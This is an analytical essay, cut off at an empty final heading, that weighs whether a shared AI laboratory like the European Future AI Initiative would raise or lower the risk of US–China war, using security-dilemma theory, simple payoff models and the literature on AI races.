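# Whether an Internationally Shared AI Research Facility Would Raise or Lower the Risk of Great-Power Conflict

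## What a shared AI research facility is and how it could affect the risk of war

A shared AI research facility is a laboratory for artificial intelligence that several states fund and govern together. Private companies, mainly American or Chinese, do most advanced AI work today, and proposals for shared facilities come mainly from governments and researchers who want an alternative. The newest example is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union.

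Supporters of such laboratories mostly talk about science, industry and independence. But AI also has military uses, and the two leading states, the United States and China, are military rivals. A laboratory outside their control, or one they ran together, could change how fast each arms and what each fears from the other. Some theories of international politics imply that this would make war more likely, and others imply the opposite. Few scholars have written directly about AI laboratories and war, so much of the reasoning has to come from work on alliances, nuclear weapons and earlier scientific collaborations.

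### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI's founders describe it as an open, non-profit research laboratory, according to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French president's office. They want to keep AI researchers in Europe and fund projects there that are too long-term for venture capital and require too much computing power and engineering for universities. They promise open science, which ordinarily means publishing methods and results, and hope the research will lead to start-ups. The release describes the programme under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the founders seem more interested in developing what comes next than in making a European copy of existing products.

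The Élysée puts the first round of funding for EFAI at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of that as seed money over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer. The remaining sum, at least €200 million, will probably come from public sources. The Commission has promised to fast-track both the approval of EFAI's legal form and an allocation that appears to be matching funds.

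The participating countries also plan to give the laboratory 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that developers use to train and run most AI systems, and a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one such chip. The plan amounts to about 11,400 chips running day and night. This is small by the standards of the leading American companies but a lot by European public standards. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project to build open language models, announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers, and EFAI would get roughly ten times that every year.

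The €1 billion probably does not include the full value of this computing time. If an hour on one chip is worth €2, an assumed round figure, five years of access would be worth €1 billion without counting any of the private money.

The trade publication Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the start date as the second quarter of 2027. Before then, EFAI must become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal entity that three or more EU countries can set up to run a common digital project. An EDIC can hold money, sign contracts and hire staff. The Commission has to approve it, and until then the launch is a political agreement with pledges attached. EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom*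 (2026). A defence ministry in Washington or Beijing would care less about the committee than about who decides what the laboratory publishes and whether member states may use its results for military purposes.

EFAI appears to be an older project renamed. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* on a "European Frontier AI initiative" with the same initials, which France, Germany and the Commission had announced the previous November and planned to launch in late March. It was also a non-profit. According to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, its planners' early priorities included AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, AI for physical machines, and "world models", which are internal simulations a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. If this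 is the same project, it has changed "Frontier" to "Future" in its name, slipped by about eight months, and gained five more founding countries.

Telecompaper describes the laboratory as working on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, while the Élysée stresses long-term open research. Both descriptions may be accurate. The politics around the launch leaned towards competition. At the close of the same Paris meeting, while presenting a separate pledge by eight European companies, President Emmanuel Macron told his audience that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. A foreign government could interpret the week's announcements as the founding of a science institute or as the entry of a third competitor.

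### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Journalists and politicians often call such projects a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory founded near Geneva in 1954. The comparison is older than the current AI boom. *CERN for AI*, an overview in the newsletter machinocene, opens with a 2017 passage in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus envied physicists their international collaboration, with its thousands of scientists and billions of dollars. Since then, the label has spread to plans that have little in common beyond public money and the involvement of more than one country.

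Several "CERNs" for AI have been proposed within the EU alone. Renda (2024), in *Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the options for a large programme on "trustworthy" AI made in Europe, including one that the Commission's own scientific advisers had proposed that March. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) then set out plans for the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that links existing centres and has no single campus. In November 2026, the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, a network with partners in 17 countries, won the competition to run the RAISE pilot, according to Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026). Sankowski's institute is one of the partners, so the same people can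 be involved in two different European "CERNs".

The most ambitious of the European plans, *Building CERN for AI*, is far larger than either. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind it, estimates that it would need €30–35 billion over the first three years, or more than €10 billion a year. EFAI's €1 billion over five years comes to about €200 million a year, plus the computing time. *Building CERN for AI* proposes a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body in which the Union and its partners share costs and control. It would have tiers of membership so that more countries could join later without getting access to sensitive technology.

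Other authors have used the comparison for purposes unrelated to European industry. In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an international project modeled on CERN that would study only the safety of advanced AI. The same year Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most tasks. The consortium's members would ban advanced AI development everywhere else.

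Three features of a shared facility's design are much more useful for judging its effect on the risk of war than the label "shared". One is membership. A *bloc facility* has neither the United States nor China as a member. EFAI is one, although an American company, AMD, helps fund it. A *joint facility* has both countries as members. A laboratory run by the United States and its allies without China would also be shared, but Beijing would have strong reason to treat it as American in a crisis.

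The risk also depends on what the facility builds. If it trains frontier AI, its systems may have military value, and rivals may want to match, steal or stop them. A facility that only studies safety produces knowledge about how to test and control such systems. In practice the two kinds of work overlap, because researchers need access to very capable models to study how they fail, and a method that makes an AI system more reliable also makes it more useful to an army. Still, a safety institute without its own frontier model is a much less attractive target.

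The last is whether the facility adds to national and company projects or replaces them. EFAI adds to them, since the Élysée's release also commits Europe to supporting its existing companies and start-ups. An additional laboratory can increase the number of competitors, while one that replaces the others reduces it, in principle to one, but only if members can make sure that nobody continues in secret. That requires far more from governments than funding research does.

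| Proposal | Members | Main work | Existing projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EFAI | Seven EU countries, with the Commission | Long-term research, possibly frontier AI | Continue |
| RAISE | European research institutes | AI for use in science | Continue |
| Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI" | EU at the core, outer tiers possible | Advanced AI at very large scale | Continue |
| Safety project of Ho and colleagues | International | Safety research | Continue |
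| MAGIC | All states that sign | Frontier AI | Stop |

Conclusions about one proposal in this table do not apply to another. An argument that MAGIC would end the race between the United States and China does not support EFAI, which would not require either country to stop anything. Similarly, the fear that a powerful new laboratory would invite attack barely applies to a network of university institutes.

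### Great-power conflict and the steps that lead to it

Great-power conflict here means war, or a crisis with threats of force, between the strongest military states, chiefly the United States and China. It excludes tariffs, export bans on chips, spying and angry speeches, which are forms of rivalry that states can tolerate for decades. A naval blockade of Taiwan with American warships on the way would count, even if nobody fired.

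People on every side of the debate argue that a shared AI research facility would affect the risk of war indirectly, through intermediate steps. Three of these steps come up often.

*Faster military development* means that a state moves money, people and computing power into weapons and military AI sooner than it would have done. An army that fears falling behind may also test less, and put a system into service before it knows how the system behaves under attack or when its sensors fail. Faster development makes any later crisis more dangerous and raises the chance that a machine's error starts one. It does not always lead to war, though, and some arms build-ups have deterred war.

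*Brinkmanship* means deliberately raising the risk of war to make an opponent back down. It works because neither side fully controls the danger. When American warships blockaded Cuba in 1962, neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leadership wanted a nuclear war, but both were under pressure because a captain or a pilot might start one anyway. A state is more likely to try brinkmanship when it believes it has the upper hand, or when it believes its opponent wrongly thinks the advantage is theirs and needs to be shown otherwise.

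A *preventive attack* is one made now because the attacker expects the target to be stronger later. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike. Suppose a government thinks it would have a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 40% chance in five years. If it considers that decline worse than the losses it would suffer by fighting, attacking looks like the better choice, even though nobody has threatened it. Japan's leaders reasoned partly in this way in 1941, when they expected the American naval programme and the oil embargo to leave them weaker every month. In AI this fear is extreme because some analysts think that the leading state could gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. A government that believed this of its rival would consider waiting almost as bad as surrendering.

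A facility can raise the risk of war at some of these steps and lower it at others. If a bloc facility published everything, both rivals could use its results, so military AI might advance faster in both countries. But the same openness would make it harder for either to get far ahead alone, which would weaken the motive for preventive attack. In a joint facility, scientists from the two countries would work side by side and learn roughly how far the other country has come. That would make panic about a secret breakthrough less likely, but the scientists would also take home skills that their armed forces could use.

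Suppose, using invented numbers, that over ten years a military AI race has a 60% chance of happening and leads to war in 2% of cases, while an attempted preventive attack has a 2% chance of happening and leads to war in half of cases. If a shared facility raises the chance of a race to 80%, it adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of war. If it also cuts the chance of an attack to 1%, it lowers the risk by 0.5 points. The total risk then falls slightly even though a race has become more likely. This calculation is crude because a race can itself lead to a preventive attack, so the two paths can overlap. Still, evidence about a single step, such as proof that Beijing increased its military AI budget in response to the facility, cannot establish whether war has become more likely. That also depends on how often the step leads to war, and there is no historical record for AI from which to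 estimate this.

### Four terms from the study of international politics

Much of the disagreement about shared facilities goes back to an older disagreement about why states fight.

**Realism** is a family of theories that explain states' behavior by power and insecurity. No authority above states can be relied on to protect a country that is attacked. Governments also cannot be sure of each other's intentions, and a friendly government may lose the next election. Realists therefore expect leaders to pay more attention to what other states can do than to what they promise. A central realist idea is the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. For example, an AI program that finds weaknesses in a country's own computer networks so that engineers can repair them will find the same weaknesses in a rival's networks,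 and the rival cannot tell from outside which use the owner intends.

In realist theory, **balancing** means trying to stop another state from dominating, either by building up one's own strength or by joining allies. France, a republic, and Russia, an absolute monarchy, allied against Germany in the 1890s despite having little else in common. The opposite choice is to side with the stronger power and hope for good treatment. Countries that pool their computers in a bloc facility may be balancing, but they may also simply want a better technology industry, and either motive can lead them to build the same facility.

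**Polarity** is the number of leading powers in the international system. The system is unipolar with one, bipolar with two (as in the Cold War), and multipolar with more (as in Europe before 1914). Because polarity depends on means, a group of states cannot become a leading power just by declaring itself one.

**Constructivism** is a family of theories holding that shared ideas and identities determine which states count as threats. Constructivists accept that weapons and wealth matter, but argue that their meaning depends on how people interpret them. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945. Both still have armed forces, and France has nuclear weapons, but neither government plans for war with the other. Constructivists would say this is mainly because decades of shared institutions and habits improved how the French and Germans see each other, though such views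 can also worsen.

### Who has the computing power

Polarity in AI depends partly on how many chips each country has. A country's strength in AI depends on computing power, researchers, data, electricity and the willingness of its companies and army to use AI. Computing power is the part that outsiders can measure best, and developers need a great deal of it to train frontier models.

A blueprint for multinational AI development from the University of Oxford puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at about 15% and the EU's at about 5%. *EU Unveils Strategy to Lead in AI-Driven Science*, a summary of the European Commission's October 2025 strategy by the auditing firm BABL AI, also puts the combined US and Chinese share at 90%, but both sources may draw on the same count. Total computing power has also grown quickly since then, so the shares are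 best treated as orders of magnitude.

National shares of computing power usually count machines by where they are located, but American companies own many data centres abroad, including in Europe. In a crisis, either ownership or location could decide who gets to use them. National shares also combine thousands of separate users. A laboratory's ability to train models depends on how many chips it can use for one task, so a country with a modest share in one place may do more at the frontier than one with a larger share spread among universities and firms.

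By this measure, AI has two leading powers, though the American share is five times the Chinese. EFAI does little to change the number of leading powers. Its public computing time comes from machines that European states own or are already planning, so the laboratory mostly brings together capacity within the EU's 5%. Even if the EU doubled its computing power while everyone else's stayed the same, it would still rank third, with a share of about 9.5%, against a little over 14% for China and 71% for the United States.

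## The realist case that a new laboratory would raise the risk

Realists argue that a new AI laboratory could raise the risk of conflict even if nobody means harm. Suppose seven European countries build one that they sincerely intend for science and industry. Officials in Beijing cannot be sure of that intention, and the founders' successors may not share it. The officials can see that the laboratory trains capable systems, which can help an army find targets and break into networks. So they bring forward some of their own military AI work as insurance. Officials in Washington see China speed up, cannot tell why, and do the same, which looks to Beijing like proof that its first worry was right. Both governments are then in more danger than before, although each acted out of caution.

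Realists developed this argument for navies, railways and missiles. None of the scholars discussed here wrote about a European laboratory like EFAI, so applying their work to one is an inference.

### How one state's safety becomes another's danger

The standard account of the security dilemma is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. He starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters will all eat well if everyone stays at his post until they trap the stag. If one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, so nobody has a reason to leave as long as he trusts the others to stay. But a hunter who suspects that another will lose his nerve, or that another distrusts a third, should go after a rabbit himself. If he voices the suspicion, the others become more likely to leave too.

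States are worse off than the hunters, because no government can bind its successors and because their precautions can threaten other states. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also cut off Germany's trade and take its colonies, whatever British ministers intended.

Governments often fail to notice that other countries may find them threatening. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson to confirm that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. Anyone who reasons this way will treat a rival's alarm as evidence that the rival plans aggression. European ministers certain that their laboratory is harmless could make the same mistake if China objected to it.

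Planners can also persuade themselves to race by overlooking the possibility that neither side will. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. In that comparison, Britain was better off building, but the memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither country would build.

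### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence, which he splits into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attacking forces. If it can spend less, it can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival can answer with a smaller one still, and the arms race dies out. The second is whether, once the forces exist, it is better to strike first or to wait. If it is better to strike first, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

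His other variable is whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defence. A fortress cannot march on the neighbouring capital, so a state that builds only fortresses reveals something about its plans. A tank can do both jobs. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Europe before 1914 comes close. | The dilemma remains, but states can often manage it. Most of history is like this. |
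| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can identify each other, but aggression can still succeed. | Doubly stable. |

Frontier AI almost certainly belongs in the top row, because an outsider can photograph a data centre from space and still not know whether its operators are using the chips to design medicines or plan cyberattacks. The operators can switch the chips from one task to the other overnight, and they can use a general-purpose model for both without changing it.

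Whether AI is offensive or defensive is much less clear. A program that finds weaknesses in software favours whichever side acts on them first. Peace between nuclear powers depends on each being able to retaliate, so, as Jervis points out, anything that protects a country's cities from retaliation counts as offensive. A European team that used AI to improve missile defence might think of its work as purely protective, but Chinese planners would see it as a threat to their deterrent.

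Beliefs about the balance between attack and defence can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914 most European leaders thought the attacker would win quickly, so they rushed to mobilise. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. A false belief that the first country to build some AI system will dominate could do similar damage.

A shared laboratory could do more to look peaceful than to keep its research from shifting the balance of power. It could publish its work, refuse military contracts and let foreign scientists visit. Shared control might also reassure outsiders a little. Jervis observed that coalitions of roughly equal states usually defend the status quo, because the winners of a conquest would quarrel over the gains, and seven governments would probably struggle to agree on an aggressive use of their laboratory. But research results are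 easy to copy, unlike a coalition's army, which one member would struggle to take for itself. Each member could pass the results to its own defence ministry, and the laboratory's openness would not prevent that.

### Why a third laboratory could make restraint harder

Two rivals that trust each other enough to hold back may stop doing so when a third developer appears, even if it is as trustworthy as they are. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

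Suppose a state gets 10 if every state shows restraint, 0 if it shows restraint while any other state races, and 7 if it races, whatever the others do. Let *p* be the chance that all the others show restraint. Restraint is worth 10 × *p* on average, so it beats racing only if *p* is above 70%.

With one rival, which the state trusts at 80%, restraint is worth 8 and the state holds back. If a second rival, independent of the first, is also trusted at 80%, the chance that both hold back is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Restraint is then worth only 6.4, so the state races. It would hold back only if it trusted the newcomer at more than 87.5%, a higher standard than the original rival had to meet.

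The literature on AI offers some support for this order of payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) studied a race between the United States and its adversaries, chiefly China, to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They assumed that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, they found a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. Their analysis did not include a third laboratory.

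The result depends heavily on three details that matter for EFAI. First, the example treats falling behind Europe as being as disastrous for China as falling behind the United States, which is hard to believe when the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI computing power. If China still received a payoff of 4 when only Europe raced, restraint would be worth 0.64 × 10 + 0.16 × 4, or 7.04, and China would hold back after all.

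The arithmetic also holds only if the two rivals decide independently. If Europe would race only when the United States did, China would still face an 80% chance that both would hold back. A critic therefore cannot fully claim both that a European laboratory is a new and unpredictable competitor and that it is an arm of the United States. If it is an arm of the United States, it may still frighten China by adding to American strength.

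Finally, states play the game only once. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) discusses how states can cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other again, because they can reward and punish past behavior. Jervis suggests breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that no state loses much from a single betrayal. Both approaches help with ordinary AI progress, where laboratories release one model after another, but they help much less if a government believes that the next breakthrough could be the last one that matters.

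If both great powers are already racing as hard as they can, a third laboratory has no restraint left to destroy. So the example applies best to things they still hold back from, such as giving AI a role in launching nuclear weapons.

### How Beijing and Washington might see a European laboratory

Chinese planners could have several reasons to count EFAI on the American side. All seven founding countries belong to NATO, an American chip company helps pay for the laboratory, and the public supercomputers it would use run largely on American-designed chips. In a war over Taiwan, Washington would ask its allies for help, and AI research might be easier for them to give than troops.

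Some evidence suggests that Chinese military analysts think this way about private companies. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Those writers treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power. The comparison is imperfect because EFAI has no American owner. But if analysts in Beijing saw a Go program from London as a sign of American strength, they may well be suspicious of a laboratory run by seven NATO governments.

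Even defensive realists, who think that states can often find safety through restraint, thought that peaceful cooperation between allies could go too far. Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, reported that they wanted limits on combining Japanese and American high technology, as part of a cautious policy towards China.

When Winston Churchill ran the British navy, he complained that small states were buying battleships they did not need, and worried that an enemy might get hold of those ships by purchase, diplomacy or force. Jervis cites this as a case of a government setting itself a very demanding standard of security. A Chinese planner who reasoned like Churchill would ask who could get hold of the laboratory's models in wartime, and would pay little attention to its charter.

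By this logic, EFAI changes the balance of AI computing power only slightly. On the shares given earlier, the United States has about 5 times as much as China. Even if Beijing counts all of the EU's share on the American side, the ratio rises only to about 5.3. The far larger laboratory that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would give Beijing much more reason for concern.

Washington would probably complain instead that a well-funded European laboratory could hire researchers from American companies and that, if it published its methods, Chinese developers could read them the same day. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a brief by the same Brussels think tank on the Franco-German plan that seems to have become EFAI, lists appropriate security measures among the conditions for success. But security conflicts with open science, and American officials might not trust seven governments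 to keep the same secrets.

The United States could also lose leverage. If Europe depends on American models, Washington can threaten to restrict access during a dispute, including one about how to treat China. It could no longer do so if Europe had a good substitute. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) described "sovereign" AI as the aim of the Commission's competition, launched in February 2026, to train a large European model. Glaser expected a stronger Europe to want more say in joint decisions with the United States and the ability to act alone, but not to become its military rival. Washington might dislike this, but it would hardly be a reason for war between allies.

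The danger of great-power conflict comes from Washington's response. To protect its lead from leaks, Washington might tighten secrecy and speed up its own military programmes. Officials in Beijing would see a faster and more secretive American effort, and might never learn that a quarrel with Europe had caused it.

### From a faster race to a war

A race can end without fighting, so the realist case also has to explain how this one might lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts, though it is about the United States and China, not a third laboratory. The three dangers it describes are war, a state losing the race it started, and humanity losing control of AI.

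They argue that racing would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some governments might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several states have given assurances that they won't, but the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system known as the "dead hand". A weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might be tempted to do the same. The machines could make mistakes that a person would catch, and an enemy might find ways to trick them.

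AI also makes it harder to know which side is stronger. Planes and missiles are fairly easy to count, whereas tests of AI systems are imprecise and often wrong. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. Two governments could therefore both expect to win.

States may also fear being overtaken. Some analysts think that advanced AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile defence without gaps possible. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge, because countermeasures could defeat such systems. Others expect spies to erase any lead quickly. But even if a disarming strike were impossible, leaders who feared one might be quicker to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would lightly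 attack the other's AI programme, since both have nuclear weapons, but they do not rule it out. They worry more that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

Some of these paths apply to a European laboratory more than others. It would speed up automation only if the great powers reacted to it. It could add directly to the confusion about who is stronger, because neither side would know whom the laboratory would help in a crisis. Open publication would clarify what the laboratory can do, but would not settle that question. The laboratory could also add to the fear of being overtaken, because a breakthrough could happen there, although that is unlikely if it is small and has few chips.

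Rendall and colleagues also think that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence now, and that American talk of a race could push it into one. If they are right, there is still some restraint to preserve, and a laboratory whose backers promise to "win this race" is a bad way to do that.

### Offensive realism

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, argues that because states can never be sure of each other's intentions, they should gather power whenever the risk is acceptable. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of the book that set out this theory, the political scientist Glenn Snyder praised it as a major theoretical advance but disagreed with its pessimism.

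Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, dismissed the idea of an offence-defence balance as not useful and denied that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other. If he is right, a European laboratory would gain little by publishing papers or banning military work, because rivals would judge it by what it could do for an army and assume that it might one day be used that way.

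The political scientist Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. He contrasted the many calls for AI that benefits all of humanity with the strong likelihood that states will use it for war. Rendall and colleagues cite him for the point that if superintelligence gave one state a decisive advantage, the world would no longer consist of states with nobody above them, because one state would stand above the rest. Mearsheimer has long thought that oceans rule this out, since armies cannot easily cross them to conquer another great power, but oceans are no barrier to software. If AI made world domination possible, an offensive realist would expect states to compete for it even harder than they competed for territory.

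However, offensive realism partly undercuts the case against a European laboratory. If great powers always seek more power, Washington and Beijing are already moving about as fast as they can, and EFAI gives them little reason to change. A new laboratory does the most harm when rivals would otherwise have held back, and offensive realists do not think they would.

### The defensive realist reply

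Defensive realists start from the same insecurity but reach a different policy. In Glaser's view, a state that wants only to be safe should consider every means of protecting itself. Sometimes it should build up its forces, but at other times it will be safer if it limits them, because a build-up would frighten a rival into a response that leaves both worse off. Such restraint is a form of self-help and does not depend on goodwill.

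Glaser also thinks that power alone is a poor guide to how safe a state is. In his university's magazine, GW Research (2012), he pointed out that distance, especially across water, makes a country harder to attack, and that nuclear weapons can deter a much richer and stronger enemy. Being second in AI would then be unpleasant but survivable. In the earlier example, suppose that a state that holds back gets 4 instead of 0 if any rival races. It then needs only a 50% chance that all its rivals will hold back for holding back to be worthwhile, and with two rivals that chance is 64%.

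Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence could, because the argument for racing depends on that assumption. If Fearon is right that countermeasures would work, China can safely watch a European laboratory for years before responding. At present, Fearon's position looks stronger for a laboratory of EFAI's size, since nothing it is likely to build soon would threaten Chinese submarines.

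Mearsheimer replies that Glaser's advice would work well if nearly all states followed it, but that the first state to try it would be surrounded by reckless ones. That state should make itself especially powerful, he argues, though he admits that this would alarm the reckless states further. He also notes how often great powers have ignored such advice. That is a fair objection to a prediction that states will show restraint, but it does not show that a European laboratory would be wrong to do so, since a laboratory with a few thousand chips gives up little by being open about them.

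A country that expects to lead in AI will find it harder to make its restraint believable. Patell and Guest examined how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise that requires a large sacrifice today may mean little once the state that made it has become far stronger, and the leaders who made it may have changed their minds or left office. But rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would use one, and in that case modest reassurance could be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could guarantee, for example, that a country's AI work will not undermine others' nuclear deterrents.

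A shared laboratory might even be one of the tools that defensive realists recommend. Glaser writes that international organisations can help states that want security by providing information, pooling resources, making cheating harder to get away with, and giving members a way to signal peaceful motives. EFAI's members could signal such motives by admitting foreign inspectors and keeping the laboratory's staff and computers apart from their armed forces. They would have to do this before a crisis, because opening the laboratory for the first time during one would not persuade other governments.

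## The realist case that a counterweight would lower the risk

Realists also argue that if no state can trust another's intentions, everyone is safest when nobody is strong enough to dominate. For centuries Britain backed the weaker side in continental European wars largely for this reason. A laboratory outside American and Chinese control could act as a similar counterweight by reducing how much either country would gain from winning an AI race and how much it would fear losing one.

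Realists disagree about whether more great powers make for more peace. Kenneth Waltz, the most influential realist of the late Cold War, thought two great powers were safer than several, because each has only one serious rival and neither depends much on allies who might drag it into war. But a shared laboratory could be a counterweight without turning its members into a third great power. It could catch up with whoever leads, supply AI to countries that do not want to depend on either rival, make it easier to refuse help to a reckless partner, or test and verify AI systems for both sides.

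### Making a decisive advantage harder to win

Much of the pressure to race comes from the belief that the winner takes everything. According to Katzke and Futerman, supporters of an American crash programme conclude from this belief that a race is inevitable and that trying to cooperate may be dangerously naive. That reasoning is much weaker if another developer would build something comparable soon after the winner, who would then have only a head start.

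Suppose that racing harder, with more chips and less testing, raises a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points but has a downside of 10, counting both money and the risk of accidents. If winning is worth 100 more than losing, the extra effort gains the state 20 on average, so racing harder is worthwhile. If a third developer can catch up quickly, the winner's lead is temporary and worth only 40. The same effort then gains 8 with the same downside of 10, so even a government that cares only about its own power would do better to hold back.

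A smaller prize also weakens the motive for a preventive attack. A government might accept losses of 60 to stop a rival from winning something worth 100, but not to stop it from winning something worth 40.

In this example, the rivals will hold back only if both expect the prize to be worth less than 50. If they think the third developer has an even chance of catching up in time, the prize is worth 70 on average, so they will still race. They would have to put that chance above about 83% to hold back.

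If the argument fails, the most likely reason is that the laboratory is too far behind. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a post introducing a formal model of an AI race, argues that once AI has automated most of the bottlenecks in AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because catching up with the United States looks very hard. If they are right, the prize stays at 100, because EFAI has far too few chips to change it.

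A laboratory that can catch up quickly is probably also good enough to try to win, and Europe has as much incentive to try as anyone else. Washington and Beijing would face a third competitor for a prize that is as valuable as before. The talk at EFAI's launch event of winning the race, which Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) put in its headline, would encourage them to see Europe as a competitor.

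Theft could also undo the benefit. If one rival can steal the laboratory's work, its extra effort might raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points instead of 20. With a prize of 40, its expected gain from racing would then be 12, more than the cost of 10. Publishing everything would stop either side from gaining an advantage through theft, but it could lower the cost of racing for both. If the cost fell from 10 to 7, even a 20-point increase, with an expected gain of 8, would make racing worthwhile again.

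| Situation | Value of winning | Added chance of winning | Average gain | Cost | Does racing pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No third developer | 100 | 20 points | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Third developer catches up quickly | 40 | 20 points | 8 | 10 | No |
| Third developer is too far behind, or races to win | 100 | 20 points | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| One rival steals its work | 40 | 30 points | 12 | 10 | Yes |
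| Its published work makes racing cheaper | 40 | 20 points | 8 | 7 | Yes |

Threats, if believable, could make dominance through AI worth less to whoever achieved it, even without a shared laboratory. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* suggests that France, Britain, the EU or other willing countries form a coalition with open membership and announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds for deterrence in advance. But brinkmanship also relies on ambiguous threats, so this approach could make a crisis more dangerous.

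### Giving other countries an alternative to choosing a side

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for a third developer in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the Oxford memo from which the earlier shares of computing power were taken. They focus on "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computers but not enough of them to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that these countries must currently either rely on American or Chinese systems or fall behind economically and militarily. If they rely on those systems, the supplier can copy their data, degrade their service or cut them off.

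In June 2026, an American export-control directive required the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Other governments learned that they could lose access to the best AI over a decision that had little to do with them.

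None of these authors argues that more choice of suppliers would prevent a war, so that step of the argument has to come from realist theory. A country whose supplier could cut off its AI overnight may have to follow that supplier into quarrels it would rather avoid. If most countries are in that position, the world divides into two blocs, and a dispute involving a minor member can pull in both leaders, as happened in 1914. With a third supplier, more countries could stay out of such disputes.

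But firm blocs can also deter war. If China's leaders expect Japan, Australia and Europe to support the United States in a war over Taiwan, they have more reason not to start one, and a laboratory that made it easier for Europe to stay out could weaken that expectation. A laboratory that loosened the blocs would make war less likely if the main danger is that a small incident escalates, but more likely if the main danger is that Beijing decides Washington would fight alone.

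The alternative may also be hardest to keep when countries need it most. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, by the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht (2025), compares several ways the rivalry could develop. If both great powers restrict their best models as military assets, Leicht writes, middle powers "must pick a patron". If they mainly want to sell AI, as countries sell oil, middle powers can make deals with both, and he thinks this might be the most stable arrangement. But his conclusion depends on middle powers having no chips or models of their own, which a successful shared laboratory would partly change.

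### Withholding help from a reckless partner

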